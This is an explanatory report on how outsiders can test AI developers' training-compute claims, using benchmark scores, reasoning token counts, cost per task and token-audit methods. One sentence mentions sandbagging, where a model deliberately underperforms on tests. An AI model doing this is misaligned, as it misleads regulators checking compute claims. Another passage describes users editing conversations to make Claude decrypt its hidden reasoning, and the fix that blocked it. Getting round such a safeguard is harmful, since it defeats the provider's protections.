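# Checking training-compute claims from reasoning token counts and cost per task

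## What is a compute plausibility check, and why do reasoning models make it harder?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators and researchers use it as a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be. Some developers publish the figure and others keep it secret. Outsiders cannot inspect the data centre where a model was trained, but they can test the model. A compute plausibility check assesses whether a model's abilities are consistent with the training compute its developer reports.

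A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Later stages often include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. Training and inference both use floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that AI chips perform.

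In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model generates a long intermediate text, made of reasoning tokens, before answering. Generating those tokens uses inference compute and tends to raise scores, so a high score can no longer be attributed to training alone.

### Counting the operations

The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

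The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a large public database of AI models, uses this rule whenever a developer discloses enough to apply it.

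The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a worked example, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The rule counts only active parameters. This matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 20 billion of them for any one token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion by mistake would give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times too high.

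The rule fits reinforcement learning less well because the model has to generate its attempts before it can be updated. Generation takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and a count that covers only the tokens used in updates omits this compute.

Another method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Epoch's example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s. At 125 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The utilisation figure is the weakest input. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that the hardware count and the parameter count could differ by up to a factor of 2.

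### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Both counts need information that many developers withhold. When too little is public, Epoch turns to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Scores on them rise with compute in a fairly regular way. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, researchers fitted S-shaped (sigmoid) curves to two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, while holding back the models at the high end of the curve. The aggregate scores of the held-back models turned out to be fairly predictable. The estimation method runs that relationship in reverse:

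1. Collect models with known training compute and record their scores on many benchmarks.
2. Keep only reference models that turn compute into ability about as efficiently as the model in question. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch kept those at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.
3. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid of score on the logarithm of training compute. In its simplest form this is s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b))), where s is the score as a fraction, x is log compute, b is the log compute at which a model scores 50%, and a is the steepness.
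4. Take the score of the model with unknown compute and read the compute off the curve: x = b + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s)).
5. Repeat for every available benchmark and take the median.
6. Cross-validate, by removing a model with known compute from the data, estimating its compute from the rest, and comparing the estimate with the truth.
7. Combine the result with whatever else is known about the developer's chips and spending.

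In its survey of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI reports an average error of a factor of 2.2 in step 6, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Individual results vary a good deal:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
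| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The errors are large because scores rise with the logarithm of compute, so a small change in score implies a large change in FLOP. Denain reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a 6-point difference implies roughly a factor of 3 in compute. Errors in the compute estimate grow near the top of a benchmark, where the sigmoid flattens. By the formula in step 4, a one-point error at a score of 95% shifts the logarithm of the estimate about five times as much as the same error at 50%.

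The reference models also go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about 6 times a year, with a very wide range of 1 to 50 times. At the central estimate, a curve fitted to models a year older than the one under test would overestimate its compute about sixfold.

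Epoch's database gives each entry one of three confidence labels, and each label stands for a 90% interval:

- Confident: within a factor of 3 either way.
- Likely: within a factor of 10.
- Speculative: within a factor of 31.

An estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP labelled "Speculative" could mean anything from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. In mid-2025 Epoch listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. Epoch labels a figure "Confident" if it comes straight from the developer, because it sees little room for error in such figures. That is reasonable for a database, but it relies on the developer's word, which a plausibility check is supposed to test.

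### Overstated and understated figures

If a developer overstates training compute, the model should perform worse than you would expect from the stated figure, and it should perform better if the developer understates it.

European law gives providers a motive to understate training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft, and these duties can be enforced with fines from August 2026. Erben and colleagues say a provider might under-report compute to avoid these duties. They suggest inferring compute from benchmark performance as a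 spot check on models that providers declare to be well below the threshold. The advantage is that the regulator needs no confidential technical information.

The benefit of overstating compute is less obvious, but a developer may want to impress investors or customers with the scale of its training. Erben and colleagues also describe a regulatory motive. If a regulator set its threshold relative to the largest known training runs, leading laboratories could disclose information strategically to move it. An inflated figure would raise the threshold and leave more models below it.

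Neither trace is proof. An honest figure will look inflated if the developer used an enormous amount of compute badly, and too low if the developer was unusually efficient. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests (sandbagging) would also help an understated figure pass.

Reasoning at inference raises a model's score without adding to its training compute, so a true compute figure can look too low for that score. Reasoning can also hide an overstated figure, because it can lift the model to the score expected from the claimed training compute even if the model was trained with less.

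### What counts as training under the EU threshold

A check also has to use the same definition of "training compute" as the claim it tests, because definitions vary. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and in particular anything that directly contributes to parameter updates. The annex on measurement does not name reinforcement learning, but the general rule clearly covers reinforcement learning updates and, on a natural reading, also covers generating the attempts those updates depend on.

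The Commission is more explicit about synthetic data, meaning training text generated by a model. If the data are not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate them, including the compute for samples it discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

Several large items need not be counted:

- training the reward models that grade attempts in reinforcement learning
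- training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs
- evaluations and safety testing
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible.

The distillation exclusion matters most for a plausibility check. A small model can gain much of its ability through distillation from a large model whose training compute is not included in the small model's total, so a low declared figure may be lawful even when the model scores well. The total also excludes inference for customers, because the Act refers to activities that take place before deployment.

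Providers may choose their own estimation method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. Any check based on benchmark scores is far less precise, and could at best detect a figure that is several times too high or too low.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without extended reasoning, in February 2025, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, that August. Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

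GPT-5 was nonetheless clearly the better model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6, with an upper bound of 139.4 on the latter's 90% interval.

A simple check based on Ho and colleagues' work would have badly overestimated GPT-5's training compute. They model capability as a straight line in log training compute, C = k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, b represents the quality of the algorithms, and k averages 0.168 across three families of Llama models. They score GPT-5 at 2.65 at its high effort setting and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. If training compute alone explained the gap of 0.56, GPT-5 would have needed e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times, as much as GPT-4.5. Allowing for five months of algorithmic progress at their central rate reduces this to about 13 times. The slope k is uncertain, but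 no value in their range comes close to giving a ratio below 1. If OpenAI had published a truthful figure for GPT-5, an examiner using this line would have suspected the company of hiding most of the training compute.

Epoch's explanation is based on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually effective. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Researchers call this kind of factor a compute-equivalent gain. In Epoch's example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the old post-training. OpenAI was under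 pressure from competitors and probably didn't have time for the experiments needed to scale up the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

Epoch counts only the final training run here. Total development spending, including experiments, probably rose between the two models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) similarly reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and improved performance by scaling reinforcement learning.

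GPT-4.5 behaves much as the method predicts. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or slightly above it, assuming it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. With Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, that implies about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from benchmark scores, about a third as much. Epoch's reference models were at least as efficient as Llama 3, which may explain some of the difference. A threefold gap is uncomfortable but within the method's normal error.

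Epoch does not estimate training compute from scores for reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they use additional compute at inference. It argues only that their training compute probably exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, given the models they are likely to build on and the hardware their developers own. The method is therefore unavailable for the most capable models, where it would be most useful. Every record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 belongs to a reasoning model, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

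Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index with a score of 166. A much larger pretraining run could explain that score, but so could more reinforcement learning on a modest base or more tokens spent on each question.

Erben and colleagues accept that inference compute weakens the link between training compute and capability, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* raises the possibility that it will completely undermine rules based on training-compute thresholds. Whether an outsider can still infer training compute from capability depends on how well they can measure inference compute. Developers often hide the reasoning itself, but customers can still see the number of tokens billed, the cost of each task and the response time. How much do these measures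 reveal about the compute used to achieve a score? If we compare models at equal inference budgets, can measured ability again serve as evidence of training compute?

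## What can an outsider observe when the reasoning is hidden?

Outsiders usually test a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers. The reasoning happens on those servers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold the raw reasoning text. With each answer, they return a usage record that gives the number of tokens they are charging for.

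### One call, step by step

Suppose an examiner sends a maths question to an OpenAI reasoning model:

1. The examiner's program sends the name of the model, the question, an effort setting such as "low" or "high" and, optionally, a maximum number of output tokens.
2. The server splits the question into input tokens.
3. The model generates reasoning tokens. OpenAI puts the number at anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.
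4. The model generates the answer.
5. The server returns the answer and the usage record, without the text of the reasoning.
6. OpenAI charges one price for the input tokens and a higher price for the output tokens, which include the reasoning.

The sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Reasoning takes up 1,024 of the output tokens. The other 162 are the answer and any formatting tokens, which the customer does not see. The list price in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that price the call would cost:

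(75 × $10 + 1,186 × $50) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.060

Reasoning accounts for $0.051 of this, or 85%. The share was similar in a real call to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, where 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the record of that call.

The examiner has only loose control over how long the model reasons. The effort setting guides the model but does not fix the number of tokens, and at any setting the model tends to use fewer tokens on easier questions. The maximum is strict, but output stops when the model reaches it, so the customer pays for the reasoning and may get no answer. A careless test would record the missing answer as a wrong one. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Some older models accept a target in tokens.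 Google lets users of Gemini 2.5 Pro set one between 128 and 32,768, although the model may go over or under it.

Several recent models cannot run without reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the effort setting "none", and Google provides no way to turn reasoning off in Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 also reject requests to turn it off. This makes compute claims harder to check, because a score without reasoning would be the closest match to the older scores that the estimation methods rely on.

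### What providers return and charge for

All three providers report a reasoning token count, but they do not report it in the same way.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with the reasoning count | `output_tokens_details.reasoning_tokens` | `thoughtsTokenCount` | `output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens` |
| Does the main output count include reasoning? | Yes | No | Yes |
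| What the customer can read | A summary, on request | A summary, on request | A summary, on request for recent models |
| What the customer cannot read | An encrypted reasoning item | An encrypted "thought signature" | An encrypted "signature" |
| Charge | All reasoning tokens, at the output price | All reasoning tokens, added to the output tokens | All reasoning tokens, at the output price |

Google's output count excludes reasoning tokens, so an examiner who uses it alone misses them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's output counts already include reasoning. Adding OpenAI's reasoning count to its output count therefore counts the reasoning twice, which gives 2,210 tokens for the sample record, 86% too many. For both companies, subtracting the reasoning count from the output count gives the tokens used for the answer. In the example in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 output tokens were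 reasoning, which leaves about 36 for the answer.

The length of a summary is a poor guide to the length of the reasoning. Anthropic uses a separate model to write its summaries and does not charge for them. Its recent models return no summary by default, only an empty block with an encrypted signature. If a safety filter removes part of the reasoning, the customer may instead receive an unreadable "redacted" block. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface in which every reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature, but the summary may be empty.

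The customer's program sends the encrypted copy of the reasoning back with the next message, and the server decrypts it so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic charges for reasoning as output when the model generates it, and again as input if it stays in the conversation. Google also counts returned signatures as input. Adding up every token in a long conversation therefore overstates how much reasoning the model generated.

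Providers change these rules often. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. Anthropic stopped returning reasoning summaries by default with Claude Opus 4.7. Occasionally the reasoning token count is missing too. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported that batch results contained no reasoning count, even though every response included a thought signature.

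### Why providers hide the reasoning

Anthropic says it hides Claude's reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which rivals would train their own models on that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale distillation operations that use thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic is also concerned that a copied model may acquire dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, without the original's safeguards.

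Even after the reasoning was encrypted, a user could sometimes get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing the earlier part of a conversation. The API now checks that the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools and the earlier messages match those used when the reasoning was generated. If they don't match, it returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on some slightly older models.

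Some reasons for hiding a model's reasoning are less commercial. Reasoning can contain private information, so Anthropic prevents unlinked accounts from reading one another's encrypted blocks on its latest models. Wang and colleagues add that raw reasoning is long and full of abandoned attempts, which may confuse readers. They also see a risk that rivals could copy a provider's methods for running agents.

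A provider can hide the reasoning text for any of these reasons and still report the number of tokens, as the big three do. For checking compute, an accurate token count is more useful than the text.

### What each measurement covers

| Observable | What it measures directly | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning token count | The tokens the provider reports as reasoning | The computation per token, and whether the tokens came from one attempt or several |
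| Visible output count | The length of the answer, which the customer can check | The reasoning |
| Time to first token | The wait before any output arrives | How much of the wait was reasoning and how much was queueing, network delay or reading the prompt |
| Total time | The duration of the whole call | The number of chips at work, and how busy they were |
| Output speed | Tokens per second while output is arriving | The size of the model, and how many customers share the chips |
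| List price | The provider's charge per million tokens | The provider's own costs and profit margin, and the number of tokens a task needs |
| Cost per task | What the customer pays for a finished task | Whether a high cost reflects many tokens, expensive tokens or extra fees |
| Score at each effort setting | How accuracy changes when the model reasons more | The tokens used at each setting, unless the examiner records them |

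Time to first token is easy to misread because the first token may belong to a summary, a short introduction or the answer itself. OpenAI suggests asking the model for a brief introduction before it reasons further, so that users see text sooner. Anthropic notes that the answer starts to arrive sooner if the customer turns the summary off, although the charge for reasoning stays the same. Two calls with equally long reasoning can therefore have very different waiting times.

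Similarly, counting only visible tokens understates output speed. If the 1,186-token sample call took 12 seconds, the model generated about 99 tokens a second on average, but counting only the 162 visible tokens would give about 14.

Each provider decides what "high" effort means for its own models, so effort settings aren't comparable across providers. The defaults also differ, with Claude Opus 5.5 set to medium and Gemini 3.1 Pro set to high. A comparison at default settings may therefore give one model far more reasoning than the other, so each score should appear with its token count.

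List prices also depend on the type of service. OpenAI charges half price for GPT-6 Astra in batch mode and double in fast mode, so a million output tokens can cost $25, $50 or $100. The output price rises by 50% when a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens. An examiner who records a cost without the service type cannot calculate the token count from it.

### Why raw counts are hard to compare

Each model has a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text differently. One might treat "unbelievable" as a single token while another splits it into three. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give an output price of $40 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, against $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's price per token is 20% lower, but if its tokenizer produced 25% more tokens from the same text, that text would cost the same on both models.

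An examiner can estimate a factor for converting between two models' token counts by running the same public text through both tokenizers. The factor will vary between English, computer code and mathematics, and nobody outside the company can test it on the hidden reasoning. The conversion is needed only to compare how much text the two models wrote. Computation can be estimated from a model's own token count, because the model does a round of calculation for each of its own tokens.

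Reasoning token counts are also ambiguous because a system can attempt a question several times at once and then combine the attempts or choose the best. A total of 60,000 reasoning tokens could come from one long attempt or ten attempts of 6,000 each. Ten parallel attempts would finish much sooner, so an unusually fast response with a very high token count is a clue that the system ran attempts in parallel. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that does more work per question. It bills all of the work behind the final answer at the model's normal token prices, and the customer sees the total.

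Many tasks also take more than one call. A model that uses tools may request a web search, read the results, reason again and request another. Each call has its own usage record, and the examiner has to add them up:

cost per task = sum over all calls of (uncached input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) + cache-writing charges + tool fees

Tool fees can be large relative to token charges. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists web search at $10 per 1,000 calls, plus the usual token charges for the text it retrieves. Five searches would add $0.05 to the $0.06 sample call, before the charges for retrieved text.

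Cached input is text that the server has already processed and stored the results for. Reusing those results saves computation, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached input on GPT-6 Astra. But caching can distort a test of effort settings. In an example from Anthropic with three requests about the same passage, the first stores 3,546 tokens in the cache and the second reuses them. The third lowers the effort setting from medium to low, which invalidates the cache, so the server has to process and store all 3,546 tokens again. The input cost rises even though the examiner asked for less reasoning. Comparing output tokens avoids this problem.

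### Repeated runs and averages

Even with the same model, question and settings, the number of reasoning tokens changes from run to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each of 60 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, six times on three models. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 Mini's longest run on a question used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as its shortest. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many as the shortest.

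A better guide to the typical variation is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.29 for repeated runs of the same question. The number of runs needed for a reliable average follows from the usual formula for sampling error:

n ≈ (1.96 × CV / e)²

Here n is the number of runs, e is the acceptable error as a fraction of the mean, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With a CV of 0.29, an average within 10% of the true mean needs about 33 runs of the question. An average within 20% needs about 9. The requirement differs a good deal between models:

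| Model | Average CV | Largest ratio of longest to shortest run | Runs per question for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.38 | 9.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 2.0 | 7 |

The last column applies the formula to Chen and colleagues' averages. It is approximate because six runs give only a rough estimate of the variation on any one question, and some questions vary much more than the average.

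A compute check rarely depends on one question, and averaging over a whole benchmark partly cancels random differences. If 60 questions used similar numbers of tokens and each had a CV of 0.29, a single run of the set would give an average within about 7% of the true average. In practice, a few long questions often make up much of the total, so the error will be larger and it is sensible to repeat the whole set a few times. More runs would not correct a provider's counter that was consistently too high, because they reduce only random error.

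## Can the reported token counts be trusted?

Only the provider sees the hidden reasoning, and it also reports how long that reasoning was and charges for it. A customer can count the tokens in a visible answer, at least where the provider publishes its tokenizer, but has no reasoning text to check the reported count against.

Misreported token counts can cost customers large sums. Wang and colleagues cite a single evaluation of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They attribute more than 60% of that cost to hidden reasoning, so misreporting 30% of the hidden tokens could have cost the customer more than $12,000.

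A 10% overcount is small compared with the other uncertainties in a compute check, but a count three times too high would make the model's inference compute look about three times too high as well. The position paper *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* distinguishes "quantity inflation", where the provider overstates usage, from "quality downgrade", where it quietly runs a cheaper model. After a downgrade to a smaller model, even an exact count could give the wrong amount of compute, because a smaller model does less computation for each token.

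### CoIn: committing to the hidden tokens

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose an audit in which the provider commits to its reasoning without publishing it. The method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text, and hashes, which are short codes that change if the underlying data change. It works as follows:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It computes an embedding for each token and each block, using a model chosen by the auditor.
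2. It hashes the embeddings for every token, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It sends this final hash to the auditor.
3. The user picks some of the blocks at random, 30% by default. For a tenth of the tokens in each block, the provider reveals the embeddings and the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. A mismatch shows that the data differ from those the provider committed to.
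4. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.
5. If the scores are too low, the user tries another block. If no attempt passes, the auditor flags the response, and the user can ask the provider to disclose the reasoning.

The hashes are meant to stop a provider from billing for more tokens than the reasoning contains, and the relevance checks to catch padding, where the provider adds meaningless tokens that cost it little to generate.

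Sun and colleagues tested CoIn by adding fake tokens to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model that shows its reasoning. The audit detected 94.7% of inflated responses on average when there were three fake tokens for every real one, as in a bill for 4,000 tokens when the model had generated 1,000. Detection fell to 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. Missing inflation this small matters more to a customer disputing a bill than to someone estimating compute.

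False alarms are a harder problem. Real reasoning includes abandoned attempts that have little to do with the final answer, and the network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine samples. The audit also exposes some of the reasoning the provider wants to hide. With 256-token blocks, an honest provider had to reveal embeddings for 38% of its blocks on average. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from the embeddings, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. A provider worried about distillation might still refuse the audit, and CoIn cannot run without the provider's cooperation.

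### PALACE: predicting the count from the answer

Wang and colleagues designed PALACE to avoid any exchange with the provider during the audit. A small language model reads the question and the answer and predicts how many reasoning tokens came between them. A reported count far from the prediction is suspicious.

The model first learns from general questions and then trains separately on mathematics, coding and medicine, using reinforcement learning with this reward:

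reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted count − true count| / true count)

If the true count is 4,000, a prediction of 3,000 scores 0.75 and a prediction of 8,000 scores 0. During an audit, a separate classifier identifies the subject of the question and selects the matching version of the model.

These results are for the version built on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper gives no unit for the two error columns, but the values appear to be percentages.

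| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error per question | Error in the total count |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 87% | 18 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 62% | 31 | 7 |
| Coding | 60% | 35 | 6 |
| Medicine | 59% | 34 | 14 |

The wording of the question and answer helps prediction. A simpler predictor that used only their lengths came within 33% on just 27% of the mathematics questions. The last column is the most useful for a compute check, which normally covers a whole benchmark.

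Some of the error on single questions is unavoidable because reasoning length varies from run to run. If run lengths followed a normal distribution with the average coefficient of variation from *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, 0.29, about a quarter of them would fall more than 33% from their own mean. Even a predictor given the exact mean would miss those runs.

PALACE also has to be trained on questions, answers and full reasoning from the provider. Wang and colleagues used open DeepSeek models, for which such data exist. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to release samples of the reasoning they currently withhold, and probably new samples whenever they changed the model.

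### One text, several token counts

Even users who could see the text could not fully verify the token count, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

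One safeguard would be to make providers publish the probability the model gave to each token, so that customers could challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is both efficient and always successful. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In their experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, a simple shortcut produced overcharges of up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens. The experiment is not evidence that any provider actually does this.

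One recommended fix is to charge by the character, which removes the incentive to overstate token counts because splitting a word differently doesn't change its length. At an average of four characters per token, a price of $50 per million tokens is equivalent to $12.50 per million characters. Customers can check the character count of visible text, but they would still have to trust the provider's count for hidden reasoning.

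*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test of visible output that accumulates evidence over many responses. Under certain conditions, the test will eventually detect a provider that misreports token counts, with a low probability of flagging an honest one. An 11% overcharge is a minor error when estimating compute, but invented or padded reasoning could cause a much larger one.

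### Evidence that does not depend on the provider's word

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that audits of this kind are unreliable because the audited party supplies the evidence. There are three main alternatives.

**Attested hardware.** Some chips can run a program in a protected area and use a key controlled by the chip maker to sign a statement identifying the program. A program running there could count tokens as the model generated them and sign the total. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the provider has to use particular graphics processors, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

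**Cryptographic proofs.** The provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights and then attaches a proof to each response that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In Song's design the proof also covers the hidden reasoning and the usage record, which is what a token audit needs. Generating a full proof is expensive:

| Method | Reported cost |
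|---|---|
| Earlier full proofs, models of up to 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes per inference |
| FlashProve, an earlier full-proof system | 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt |
| Song's prototype, a model of 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds of GPU time |
| Checks on a random sample of the computation | Milliseconds |
| TensorCommitments, on LLaMA2 | 0.97% more time for the provider, 0.12% for the customer |

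The first figure comes from *Sable* (2026), and the second and third come from Song. The sampled checks come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026). The methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees than a full proof. The sampled checks, for instance, rely on statistical differences between models.

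Song's method also checks only a sample. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Long reasoning may also increase proving time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that doubling the context from 8 to 16 tokens on a small model raised proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, but a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens.

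In **re-execution**, a third party runs the same model on the same input, with the same random seed, and counts the tokens itself. Each check takes about as much compute as the original response, so checking one response in a hundred would add roughly 1% to the total. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that repeats a computation only when someone disputes the result, so it usually needs about as much compute as normal inference.

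Re-execution requires the model to produce the same output each time. Small rounding differences between runs can change one token, and then every token after it. The third party also needs the weights, the full input and the seed. A customer of a closed provider has none of these, but a regulator's auditor might get access to them under a confidentiality agreement.

### The elapsed-time check

Customers can already do a rough check with a clock. A model generates the tokens of a single attempt one after another, so elapsed time limits how long that attempt can be:

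maximum tokens in sequence ≈ generation speed × elapsed time

Suppose a response takes 40 seconds and the model generates 100 tokens a second. That allows about 4,000 tokens. If the bill is for 12,000, there are three possible explanations:

- The system ran several attempts in parallel, at least three at that speed.
- The model generated tokens faster than assumed, at about 300 a second.
- The count is wrong.

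In the first two cases the model did generate 12,000 tokens, so the count is still a sound basis for estimating compute. The examiner would overestimate compute only in the third case, by a factor of three if the true count was 4,000.

The weak point is the assumed speed. An examiner can measure it by requesting a long visible answer with as little reasoning as possible, but the model may generate hidden reasoning at a different speed. Many systems use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The method works better on predictable text, so speed can change within a single response.

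Timing several requests lets the examiner separate generation speed from fixed delay. Suppose responses billed at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens take 25, 45 and 85 seconds. Each additional 1,000 tokens takes 10 seconds, which implies a speed of 100 tokens a second and a fixed delay of 5 seconds. If visible text from the same model arrives at only 33 tokens a second, the examiner should ask why the reasoning appears to be three times as fast.

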